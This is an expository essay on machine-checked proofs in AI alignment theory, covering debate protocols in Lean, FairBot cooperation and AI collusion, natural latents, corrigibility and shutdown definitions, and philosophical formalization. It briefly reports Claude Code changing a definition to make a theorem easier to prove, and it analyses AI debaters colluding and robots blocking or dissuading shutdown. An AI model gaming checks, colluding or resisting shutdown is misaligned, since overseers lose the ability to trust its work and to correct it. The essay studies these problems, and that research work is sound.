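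Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that generality is the obstacle to verifying alignment. He accepts that people might verify one fixed system at one moment, but general AI would keep modifying itself, and no algorithm can tell for *every* system whether its safety will survive the next change. Like the earlier results, this doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system. Designers could build a system that can't alter its proof checker and installs a change only with a proof that the change preserves safety. Safety would then persist by induction, as it does for the kettle. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, and they could block many useful changes, but his theorem doesn't measure how many.

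Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a safe and trusted system can't be generally intelligent, as they define these terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and *trusted* if people assume it is safe. Their proof uses a program that asks the system whether the program always stops, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. A safe system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove this, but the system can never give the correct answer. It therefore fails their definition of general intelligence, which requires it to solve every problem that a human can provably solve. The theorem is sound, but a system that fails only on trick questions about itself could still do useful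 work, such as curing diseases.

Stronger support would be a proof that, for some task people care about, no system able to do it can be proved safe. None of these papers contains one. Repeated failures to build verified systems that match ordinary ones would also count, and here the reply is better supported. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark's example of turning what a neural network has learned into verified code is adding numbers, which is far simpler than what a language model does. Even for networks that always stop, verification can take a great deal of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

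Someone also has to be able to write the property down. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation is a specified event and "not a model of harm". A gatekeeper can check for an instruction that opens the taps, but a chatbot that talks someone out of seeing a doctor only outputs text, and no instruction in its code corresponds to the harm.

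## Alignment theory already written in proof assistants

Mathematicians formalized the halting theorem in Lean for their own purposes, but alignment researchers have had to formalize alignment theorems themselves and have done only a handful so far. One of the earliest attempts arose from a problem with self-modifying systems that install a change only when they can prove it is safe.

### An agent that trusts its successor

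Suppose a kitchen robot acts only if it can prove, in some formal system $S$, that the action is safe, and it wants to install a more capable successor that follows the same rule. An outside observer can see that the successor will be safe as long as everything $S$ proves is true. But the robot has to prove within $S$, for every action the successor might take, that *if* $S$ proves the action safe, *then* the action is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that $S$ can prove such a conditional only when it can prove the "then" part. The robot would therefore have to verify all its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable one.

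In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial way around this in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. They assumed that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinite set so big that HOL4's logic can't prove there is one. This let them construct a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 and turn a proof that a statement is provable into a proof of the statement itself. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves. HOL4 checks every step of such a proof, but the large cardinals remain an assumption. The formalization is a tool for reasoning about agents and doesn't include an agent itself.

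### A debate protocol in Lean

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that are too long or difficult for a person to work through. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and a person or a weaker system judges. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, with a mathematical model in which the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a Lean proof of a more realistic theorem from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

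The question in this model is the outcome of a long computation with $t$ steps. Each step consults an *oracle*, which answers yes with some fixed probability that depends on the earlier steps. The oracle stands in for human judgement. The Lean code has three players:

1. Alice states the probability that the oracle would answer yes at the current step.
2. If Bob accepts her figure, a coin weighted to match it settles the step, and the debate moves on.
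3. If Bob objects, Vera, the judge, consults the oracle about that one step, and her verdict ends the debate.
4. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the answer.

Suppose Alice claims that people would approve a step in a robot's plan 90% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Bob objects, so Vera asks for 100 human judgements. About 30 of them approve the step, so Alice loses.

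The theorem requires the computation to be *$K$-Lipschitz*, meaning that changing all the oracle's probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K\varepsilon$. For a computation of $t$ steps, Alice and Bob then need a number of oracle queries that grows like $K^2 t \log t$, while Vera needs only about $K^2$, regardless of $t$. Estimating a probability to within about $1/K$ takes roughly $K^2$ samples. Vera has to do this only once, while Alice and Bob have to do it at every step, with an extra factor of $\log t$ to make a bad estimate unlikely at any of the $t$ steps.

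The protocol has *completeness* 3/5 and *soundness* 3/5. Completeness means that if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets that result with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. Soundness gives an honest Bob the same guarantee when the right answer is no. Irving told Buzzard that all that matters is that both numbers exceed 1/2, and repeating the debate can then make the result more reliable. If the player arguing for the right answer is honest, the majority result of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

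According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version ignores memory and counts only oracle queries as time, so a judge could do any amount of other calculation without adding to its measured time. The protocol is just 17 lines of Lean without comments, so anyone can confirm that Vera, the judge, doesn't exploit this. Of the seven project files Reservoir describes, four contain definitions and three contain the theorems, their proofs and the query counts. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the original in one respect, because it requires the computation to be insensitive only to changes from the actual oracle, while the paper compares every pair of oracles.

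The checker therefore covers nearly all of the theorem but very little of the case for debate. The guarantee requires an honest player on the right side, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces one. It also assumes that human judgement has stable probabilities. Even an honest debater may fail if a dishonest one makes an argument that is too hard to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a new protocol. The Lean proof covers only the 2023 protocol, from a paper that Irving called "just a baby step".

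### Two FairBots

Debate also fails if Alice and Bob collude. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model collusion as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary players defect.

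The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a single changed comment in its opponent's code makes it defect. In 2014, a group that included MIRI researchers described FairBot, which is less fragile. It cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system $S$, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as $S$ proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. But two FairBots seem unable to cooperate, since each first needs a proof that the other will.

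Löb's theorem shows that they do cooperate. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement, in the language of $S$, that $S$ proves $\varphi$. The theorem is:

$$\text{if } S \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi.$$

Let $A$ mean that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ that the second does. From the code, $S$ can prove that $A$ is equivalent to $\Box B$ and that $B$ is equivalent to $\Box A$. The rest is short:

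1. Suppose $\Box(A \wedge B)$. A proof of both statements gives a proof of each, so $\Box A$ and $\Box B$.
2. $\Box B$ makes the first FairBot cooperate and $\Box A$ makes the second cooperate, so $A \wedge B$.
3. $S$ can carry out this reasoning, so $S$ proves $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves $A \wedge B$.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

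Löb's own proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that $S$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. $\Box\psi$ implies both $\Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$ and $\Box\Box\psi$, which together imply $\Box\varphi$. If $S$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $S$ proves $\psi$, hence $\Box\psi$, hence $\varphi$.

The same argument can't show that two FairBots defect. A FairBot defects when no proof exists, and $S$ can't prove that any statement lacks a proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if $S$ proved that even one statement has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

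Writing this in Lean requires care, because Löb's theorem is about what $S$ proves and not about what is true. A tempting shortcut treats $\Box$ as an operation on Lean's own propositions:

```lean
theorem naive_lob (box : Prop → Prop)
    (lob : ∀ p, (box p → p) → p) : box False :=
  Classical.byContradiction fun h => lob False h
```

The hypothesis `lob`, which resembles Löb's theorem, implies `box False`, meaning that $S$ proves a falsehood. A FairBot that relied on this $S$ would cooperate with a program that always defects. A faithful version has to represent the sentences and proofs of $S$ as objects in Lean, separate from Lean's own statements.

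A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026) formalizes the 2014 programs in Lean. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the formalization puts no limit on the length of proofs. Without a limit, who cooperates can be calculated mechanically in *provability logic*, the logic of $\Box$. Slides from ITP School 2023 describe an earlier formalization of this logic in the proof assistant HOL Light, with a decision procedure. The calculation of who cooperates goes up in levels. At level 0 every statement counts as provable, and at each higher level a statement counts as provable if it was true at all the levels below. The programs make the moves that the calculation settles on. In this table C is cooperation, D is defection, and FairBot's move comes first. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects.

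| FairBot's opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | All higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| A program that always defects | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| CupodBot | C, D | D, C | D, C |

### A limit on the length of proofs

A FairBot that searches for a proof with no length limit will run forever if there isn't one, so it never defects. Duclaux and colleagues formalize programs whose search is limited. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs with at most $k$ symbols. Two DupocBots still cooperate if $k$ is large enough, which follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

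The match between DupocBot and CupodBot takes two levels to settle in the table, but the version with a limit $k$ on proof length had been an open problem since 2022. Duclaux and colleagues solved it using a symmetry. Their system treats C and D as interchangeable constants, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also exchanges DupocBot and CupodBot, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect and CupodBot must cooperate, for every $k$.

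Other matches became harder, including DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove, in at most $k$ symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols finds nothing. Going through the possible proofs one by one would take far more than $k$ symbols. If DupocBot found a short enough proof, $S$ would also have a proof, of about $k$ symbols, that $S$ contains no contradiction of about that length. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist. In the 2014 setting, a program could get around a similar obstacle by using a stronger formal system, but a stronger system doesn't help when the constraint is length.

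In Duclaux and colleagues' main library of eight programs, the outcomes of 2 of the 36 pairings depend on whether the short proof exists. The Lean theorems for those pairings are conditional, with a different outcome for each case. For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof doesn't exist, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption. This handles the gap well because the uncertainty is explicit in the theorem itself.

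AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements themselves, and readers can concentrate on ten definitions to understand what the theorems mean. These definitions rest on Reservoir's *Foundation*, a Lean library for logic that already included Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A smaller project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), formalized nine such programs with handwritten proofs. An AI pipeline then reproved 40 of the project's 45 outcomes without help.

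The Lean proofs cover only which programs cooperate with each other. The paper's main conclusion, that AI systems collude more when they know more about each other, comes from simulations that use those outcomes as input. In the simulations, each program gets partial information about its opponent, and transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs cooperate only if they are at least 80% confident, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every simulated population reaches full cooperation at 0.48. The jump may be this sharp because the program library is small. Duclaux and colleagues also say that much work remains to connect their toy programs to large neural networks.

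### A theorem that people had failed to prove

In the examples so far, people had found the central arguments before anyone wrote them in Lean. In *Redux* (2026), David Lorell reports a Lean proof of a theorem that he and John Wentworth had announced a year earlier with a faulty proof. The theorem concerns *natural latents*, which are part of a theory of when different minds will use the same concepts. Suppose two thermometers are in the same kettle. The water's temperature explains why their readings agree, and either reading is enough to determine that temperature. A variable with both properties is a natural latent of the two readings.

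Real examples satisfy these conditions only approximately, and the variable may be partly random. The theorem is that some non-random variable $\Gamma$, calculated from the readings $X$ and $Y$, does nearly as well as any variable $V$:

$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y) \;\le\; C\,\big[I(X;Y\mid V)+I(V;X\mid Y)+I(V;Y\mid X)\big].$$

Here $I(X;Y\mid V)$ is the information the readings still share once $V$ is known, and $H(\Gamma\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Gamma$ that remains after seeing $X$. The constant $C$ is the same for all finite variables.

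The original proof gave a constant of 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. After about a month of work with language models, Lorell had a Lean proof with $C = 1771$, which he declined to write out in prose because it was so ugly. Readers reduced the constant to less than 7, and a computer calculation outside Lean showed it must be more than 2.

One reader had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, by hand, before Lorell published. With a little connecting code, Lorell's files proved that version too, and the result passed Comparator, so that reader didn't have to trust any AI system's account of what it had proved. Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of variables, read the definitions, and said he was happy with the formal statements. Lean accepted the proof, but he later realized that he had proved the theorem for *weak* natural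 latents, which can be determined from all the variables but one, when he had meant *strong* ones, which can be determined from any single variable.

### Three papers that advertise Lean proofs

AI safety papers now mention Lean in their abstracts or main text but use it to check only part of their argument. Three papers from 2026 differ in which parts they check.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when an agent can safely stop consulting its teacher. Suppose a robot has $N$ candidate programs for judging whether milk has gone off, and one of them is right. It also has a *separating set* of test cases, meaning that any two candidates that agree on all the tests agree on every input. While the remaining candidates disagree on a test, the robot asks the teacher for the answer and discards the candidates that got it wrong. Each question eliminates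 at least one candidate, so the robot needs at most $N - 1$ questions. Lu proves in Lean that this procedure stops, stays within this limit and ends with a program that is right on every input.

The difficulty is getting the separating set, and Lu shows that no algorithm can produce one for every family of candidates. For example, suppose one candidate always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on input $n$ if some program $T$ stops at exactly step $n$, and 0 otherwise. If the two agree on a separating set, they agree everywhere, so $T$ never stops. An algorithm that always found separating sets would therefore solve the halting problem. Lean checks the core of this reduction, but Lu states that the Lean code does not include the halting theorem for programs with an oracle, which the reduction relies on. An appendix lists the claims that still need formal proofs.

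*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that auditors shouldn't assume a coding agent with a frozen model has stopped improving, because the agent might rewrite its *scaffold*, the tools and tests around the model. The paper's Lean theorems assume the statistical content rather than prove it. One theorem assumes that each round of revision raises expected quality by at least some amount, and that quality can't exceed 1. The gains then have to shrink towards zero, because their sum can't exceed the gap between the starting quality and 1.

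They also state a converse, that quality grows without bound if the gains never fall below a fixed amount. This is informative only for a measure of quality with no maximum, because such gains would eventually push quality past any maximum. If the maximum were 1, for example, an agent that started at 0.5 and gained 0.01 per round would pass it after 51 rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognize that the assumption of a maximum is the real difficulty. They also say that Lean can't check whether a scaffold rewrite expands what a frozen model can do, and they propose an experiment to test this but don't run it.

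The formal work in Lean was still useful to them because it turned up a counterexample to their conjecture that choosing the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent. In the counterexample, two agents each reach one answer, and the answers are different but equally good.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies a similar method to law. European law requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, but clients can't easily tell whether a provider's staff have kept that ability. A provider can make its claim that they have credible by promising to pay a multiple of the client's loss, provided that courts will enforce the promise. Suppose courts enforce up to four times the loss when they see a real oversight business to protect, and only the loss itself otherwise. If a promise persuades clients only when they expect courts to enforce at least double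 the loss, the market has two stable states. In one, clients expect four times the loss and pay for oversight, so courts continue to protect the business. In the other, clients expect less than double and don't pay for oversight, so courts see no business to protect and enforce only the loss itself.

Bauer's Lean code has seventeen theorems and uses no axioms, not even the standard three. The theorems establish that any suitable increasing function has a stable point, and that a market below the tipping point stays there. Both results hold whatever the function describes. Bauer lists several results he hasn't formalized, including the condition for a second stable state and the formula for recovery times. The estimate that England's tipping point is 1.77 times the loss comes from calibration.

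| Paper | Lean checks | The conclusion also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | The elimination procedure and the core of the impossibility argument | The halting theorem for programs with an oracle; a teacher who is always right |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | The algebra, given statistical hypotheses | Evidence that scaffold rewrites expand what a frozen model can do |
| Bauer | General facts about increasing maps | The condition for two stable states; how courts really decide |

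Lu's list is the most useful to a reader because it shows exactly which proofs still need checking by hand. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put their assumptions into the hypotheses, which is just as honest, but a reader has to go through each theorem to find the assumptions.

### People write the statements and AI writes the proofs

*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a Manifund funding proposal from a mathematician with some Lean experience, aims to check alignment theory more systematically. For each result, the proposer would write a short article in ordinary mathematical language, containing only the definitions and the statement. They would then translate it into Lean without help from AI, putting `sorry` in place of the proof and adding a few simple lemmas to test the definitions. AI systems would supply most of the proofs, and Comparator would check that the proofs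 match the statements.

The proposer wants to keep AI away from the statements after seeing Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. This division of labour works best when a statement is short and its proof is long, as with Lorell's theorem. But the plan would let the solver fill in some definitions if the surrounding lemmas determine their meaning, and this needs checking because a lemma that is too weak would allow a useless definition.

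Candidates include work by Wentworth and by Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, and older MIRI research such as *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. The budget ranges from \$7,000 for two months to \$30,000 for six, and most of it is salary. Manifund lists the project as still collecting pledges, which go back to donors if it misses its minimum or isn't approved. A related proposal, Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, would require Lean proofs from AI systems that research the theory of how neural networks work.

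The proposer concedes that theoretical alignment research lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. This limits what the project could achieve, because it can formalize only what someone has already made precise.

### The best-known theorems are still on paper

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked version of the power-seeking theorems by Turner and colleagues, Thornley's shutdown theorems or Nayebi's corrigibility theorems. Li's Lean version of the utility theorem, which has a faulty axiom, comes closest among the results that people cite most often in arguments about advanced AI.

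The mathematics is not the obstacle. The counting step at the centre of the power-seeking argument takes a few lines:

```lean
theorem swap_count {S : Type*} [Finite S] [DecidableEq S]
    (r : S → ℝ) (off tea : S) :
    Nat.card {σ : Equiv.Perm S // r (σ tea) < r (σ off)} =
    Nat.card {σ : Equiv.Perm S // r (σ off) < r (σ tea)} :=
  Nat.card_congr (Equiv.subtypeEquiv
    (Equiv.mulRight (Equiv.swap off tea)) fun σ => by simp)
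```

Over all possible shuffles of the rewards `r`, Off beats tea exactly as often as tea beats Off. Most of the work around this step would be defining what an agent can reach from each state, which policies are optimal, and when one set of options contains a copy of another. Zhang's Lean work on reinforcement learning could supply the basic MDP. One remaining choice would be whether to include policies that act at random, as Turner and colleagues do, or exclude them, as Thorstad does in presenting the theorem.

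Nayebi's single-round theorem would probably be the easiest of the three to formalize. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the AI system has three moves and the human has two, and the off switch works if the system enters a shutdown state whenever it waits and the human replies "off". His theorem for many rounds would benefit more from formalization, since anyone who tried to prove in Lean that its assumptions hold for some patient agent would have discovered that no patient agent can satisfy them.

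Formalizing Thornley's first theorem would require exact definitions of its six conditions. Thorstad rejects one of them but accepts the proof. Critics of Turner's theorems likewise dispute the assumptions, not the proofs, so checking the proofs by machine would probably change few minds. Shared Lean definitions could still help, because a critic could replace the assumption that every permutation is equally likely with a claim about what training favours and see exactly which theorems fail.

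## How to test whether a definition fits the concept

Disputes about a theorem's assumptions are often about whether a formal definition fits a vague word. Philosophers have worked on that question for decades, and logicians have used computers to look for flaws in several famous philosophical arguments. Their experience suggests some ways to test a formal definition of a word like "corrigible".

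### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. One of his standard examples is "fish", a word that once covered whales. Biologists needed a concept that supports general laws, so in their own work they replaced the everyday one with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales.

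The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the four things Carnap wanted from a new concept:

- *Similarity*: people can use it in place of the old one for the purpose they have in mind.
- *Exactness*: it has clearer rules of use than the old one.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state general laws or theorems.
- *Simplicity*: if two candidates do equally well otherwise, the simpler one is better.

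These requirements are matters of degree, and a concept can do worse on one and better on another. Excluding whales made the concept of a fish less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) adds two requirements that cannot be traded off: the new concept must be unambiguous and must not lead to contradictions. Writing a definition in Lean makes it unambiguous, but the axioms can still introduce contradictions, as they did in Li's version of the utility theorem.

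On Carnap's view, a replacement for a concept can be better or worse for some purpose, but not uniquely correct. Botanists use a concept of "berry" that includes bananas and excludes strawberries, which Brun considers fine for botany but inappropriate in cooking. Anyone who proposes a definition of power should therefore state its purpose, such as predicting whether an AI system will resist shutdown, before others judge it.

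Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague. His work on the word "confirms" supports him. In 1945 Carl Hempel pointed out that plausible rules about evidence seem to imply that any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Let $E$ be "the kettle is hot" and $H$ be "the moon is made of cheese":

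1. $E$ confirms $E$.
2. Evidence for a claim is also evidence for a stronger claim that implies it, in the way that a successful prediction supports a theory. So $E$ confirms "$E$ and $H$".
3. Evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever follows from it. So $E$ confirms $H$.

Carnap answered that "confirms" has two meanings. Evidence can *raise* the probability of a hypothesis, or it can leave the hypothesis with a *high* probability. If a test result lowers the probability that a kettle is safe from 99% to 95%, the kettle is still probably safe, but the result is evidence against its safety. Step 2 works for the first meaning and step 3 for the second, and no single meaning supports both.

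Strawson's objection has more force in AI safety. People worry that AI systems will take control away from them, and a new definition of "power" doesn't make that worry disappear. Brun advises deciding in advance which uses of the old concept the new one has to preserve, and rejecting the new one if it doesn't.

### Testing a sentence by what follows from it

Explication deals with one concept at a time, but a theorem formalizes whole sentences. Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, propose judging a formal sentence by the arguments in which it can appear. Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, sets out the two criteria from Peregrin and Svoboda's later book. The first is that whenever the formal version of an argument is valid, people should also find the original argument correct. The second is that a formal sentence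 is better the more of the correct arguments it makes valid.

A traditional example is "Every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal." Someone might treat "head of a horse" as a single property $F$ and "head of an animal" as another, $G$. The conclusion then says that every $F$ is a $G$, which has no connection to the premise about horses, so the argument comes out invalid. A better version takes the phrases apart:

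$$\forall x\,\big(\exists y\,(Hy \wedge Ixy) \to \exists y\,(Jy \wedge Ixy)\big),$$

where $Hy$ means that $y$ is a horse, $Jy$ that $y$ is an animal, and $Ixy$ that $x$ is a head of $y$. This does follow from the premise. Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, explains why one valid version is enough to show that an argument is valid, even though cruder versions of the same argument are invalid. The acceptable versions form a hierarchy, from less specific to more specific.

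The criteria have two weaknesses. A sentence can appear in infinitely many arguments, so nobody can test them all, and Peregrin and Svoboda settle for a large and varied sample. The criteria also can't distinguish two logically equivalent formulas. An author could translate two equivalent English sentences into the same formula, which would make the proof of their equivalence trivial. An alignment researcher would make a similar mistake by translating both "corrigible" and "safe to switch off" as "never blocks the button" and then presenting it as a theorem that corrigible agents are safe to switch off.

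### Anselm's argument

Anselm, an 11th-century theologian, argued that God exists because God is the greatest thing anyone can conceive of, and something that doesn't exist would not be the greatest. The philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published a formal version in 1991 with three premises:

- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
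- If that thing doesn't exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

*A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that Prover9, an automated theorem prover, derived the argument's conclusion from its last premise alone.

The translation was at fault. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017) explain in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* that Prover9's language has no equivalent of the word "the" in "the greatest conceivable thing". Their earlier workaround used one formula for two different claims. With a more faithful translation, Prover9 needs all three premises.

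Prover9's output had meanwhile prompted them to write a valid one-premise argument by hand. It uses a logical rule that if a simple statement about "the so-and-so" is true, then there is a so-and-so to talk about, whether or not it exists in reality. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist. The premise then implies that something conceivable is greater than it. But the rule implies that there is a greatest conceivable thing to talk about, and by its description nothing conceivable is greater than it. This is a contradiction, so the greatest conceivable thing exists.

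The computer work established which premises each version needs, and a second program found models showing that the three premises are consistent, but neither result settles whether the premises are true. A sceptic also has as much to object to in the shorter argument as in the original. Someone who thinks there is no greatest conceivable thing, just as there is no greatest number, would have rejected the second of the original premises. Under the rule about "the", that person now has to reject the remaining premise, because it would require something to be greater than a thing that isn't there.

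### Gödel's argument

In notes from 1970, the logician Kurt Gödel took some properties to be *positive* and defined a godlike being as one that has every positive property. He then argued that a godlike being necessarily exists. The proof uses the *essence* of a thing, which he defined as a property that entails all the thing's properties. Benzmüller and Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reported a contradiction in these axioms, which they had found with the theorem prover Leo-II. In outline:

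1. Nothing can be different from itself. "Being different from itself" therefore entails every property, since no exception is possible.
2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is an essence of everything.
3. In Gödel's sense, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. So nothing can exist necessarily.
4. But Gödel counts necessary existence as positive, and his axioms imply that something could have any given positive property.

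The definition lacks the clause that a thing must have its own essence. The logician Dana Scott had added this clause when he copied out the notes, which makes the axioms consistent. On a mailing list, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the problem a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller (2022), in the thread *Odifreddi*, replied that as far as he knew, nobody had found it before. Both seem right. Readers had overlooked the missing clause for decades because they took it for granted that a thing has its own essence.

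Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had verified Scott's version by computer in 2014, according to *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes a different problem with Scott's version. The premises imply *modal collapse*, meaning that everything true is necessarily true. Under modal collapse, if Alice had tea this morning, she could not have had coffee instead. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had found the collapse by hand, and theorem provers quickly confirmed it.

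C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed the definitions to avoid modal collapse, and computer checks confirmed that both succeeded. But Anderson's version allows more than one godlike being. Fitting's version counts a property as positive only if the same things have it in every possible situation, so honesty could be positive only if honest people could not have been dishonest. Computers have established what each set of premises implies, but philosophers still disagree about whether any of the sets is true and which repair has the least serious drawbacks. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) revisits the problem of modal collapse.

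### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves by denying that everyone has a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle. Their paper *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that automated provers helped reveal hidden issues in the argument. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes these issues as minor and fixed, and adds that the formal steps correspond directly to Gewirth's own.

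That correspondence lets critics point to the exact step or premise they reject, but it gives them no new reason to accept the premises. For example, someone who denies that needing freedom gives a person a *right* to it can still reject the conclusion.

Of the three cases, this one is closest to an alignment argument because it is also an attempt to derive how an agent must behave from what the agent wants.

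### Six tests

These cases and Brun's recipe for explication suggest six tests for a formal definition. Running them roughly in this order avoids refining a theorem about agents that can't exist.

| Test | What a machine can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit something that satisfies the assumptions | Check an example, and often find one | Whether the argument is about things like that |
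| Prove small lemmas about clear cases | Prove or refute each lemma | Which cases are clear |
| Search for counterexamples | Go through every case in a finite model | What the model leaves out |
| Drop assumptions one at a time | Try to prove the theorem without each one | Why the theorem didn't need an assumption |
| Compare rival definitions | Prove them equivalent, or find a case that separates them | Which definition suits the purpose |
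| Write out the bridging premise | Check that the conclusion follows from it | Whether it is true |

The first test should require an example with the features that matter, such as an agent that prefers coffee to tea. Asking for just *any* example would not have exposed the problem in Li's axioms, because a totally indifferent agent satisfies them.

### A toy definition of corrigibility

Suppose someone proposes that an agent is corrigible if it never blocks the shutdown button. To test this by machine, we need a small model. Alice either wants her kitchen robot to stop or doesn't, and the robot can tell which. In each case it works, idles, blocks the button or talks Alice out of pressing it. If Alice wants the robot to stop and it neither blocks the button nor dissuades her, she presses the button, and the robot either stops or carries on. With four options in each of two cases and two responses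 to the button, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible robots.

```lean
inductive Move | work | idle | block | persuade

structure Robot where
  ifWanted : Move   -- what it does if Alice wants it to stop
  ifNot : Move      -- what it does if she doesn't
  obeys : Bool      -- whether it stops when she presses

def Corrigible (r : Robot) : Prop :=
  r.ifWanted ≠ Move.block ∧ r.ifNot ≠ Move.block

theorem idler : Corrigible ⟨.idle, .idle, true⟩ := by
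  simp [Corrigible]
theorem persuader : Corrigible ⟨.persuade, .work, true⟩ := by
  simp [Corrigible]
theorem ignorer : Corrigible ⟨.work, .work, false⟩ := by
  simp [Corrigible]
```

The definition passes the first test. The robot that always idles satisfies it, and so does a more useful robot that works until Alice presses the button and then stops.

The definition of corrigibility does badly on clear cases. Brun recommends listing such cases before introducing a definition. For mineral hardness, diamonds should come out harder than most other minerals, and "harder than" should be transitive. He says that a definition on which diamonds are soft has failed. A robot that talks people out of pressing the button is clearly not corrigible, yet a Lean proof shows that it meets the definition. A robot that leaves the button alone but carries on after Alice presses it also meets it. The robot that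 does nothing is a less obvious case. It is perfectly safe to switch off, but it fails the 2015 requirements because they also require an agent to pursue its ordinary goal.

To search for counterexamples, we need a claim that should be true of every corrigible robot, such as "if Alice wants it to stop, it ends up off". Of the 32 robots, 18 never block the button, but 12 of those violate the claim. Only 2 of the remaining 6 also work when Alice is happy for them to continue. A computer can do this search instantly, and programs such as Nitpick, the model finder used with Isabelle, do the same kind of search for more complicated theories.

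### One repair, tested again

The failures suggest a better definition: an agent is corrigible if, whenever Alice wants it to stop, she presses the button and it stops, and whenever she doesn't want it to stop, it works. Only 2 of the 32 robots satisfy this. The only difference between them is that one keeps working while Alice reaches for the button and the other idles, and neither behavior seems objectionable.

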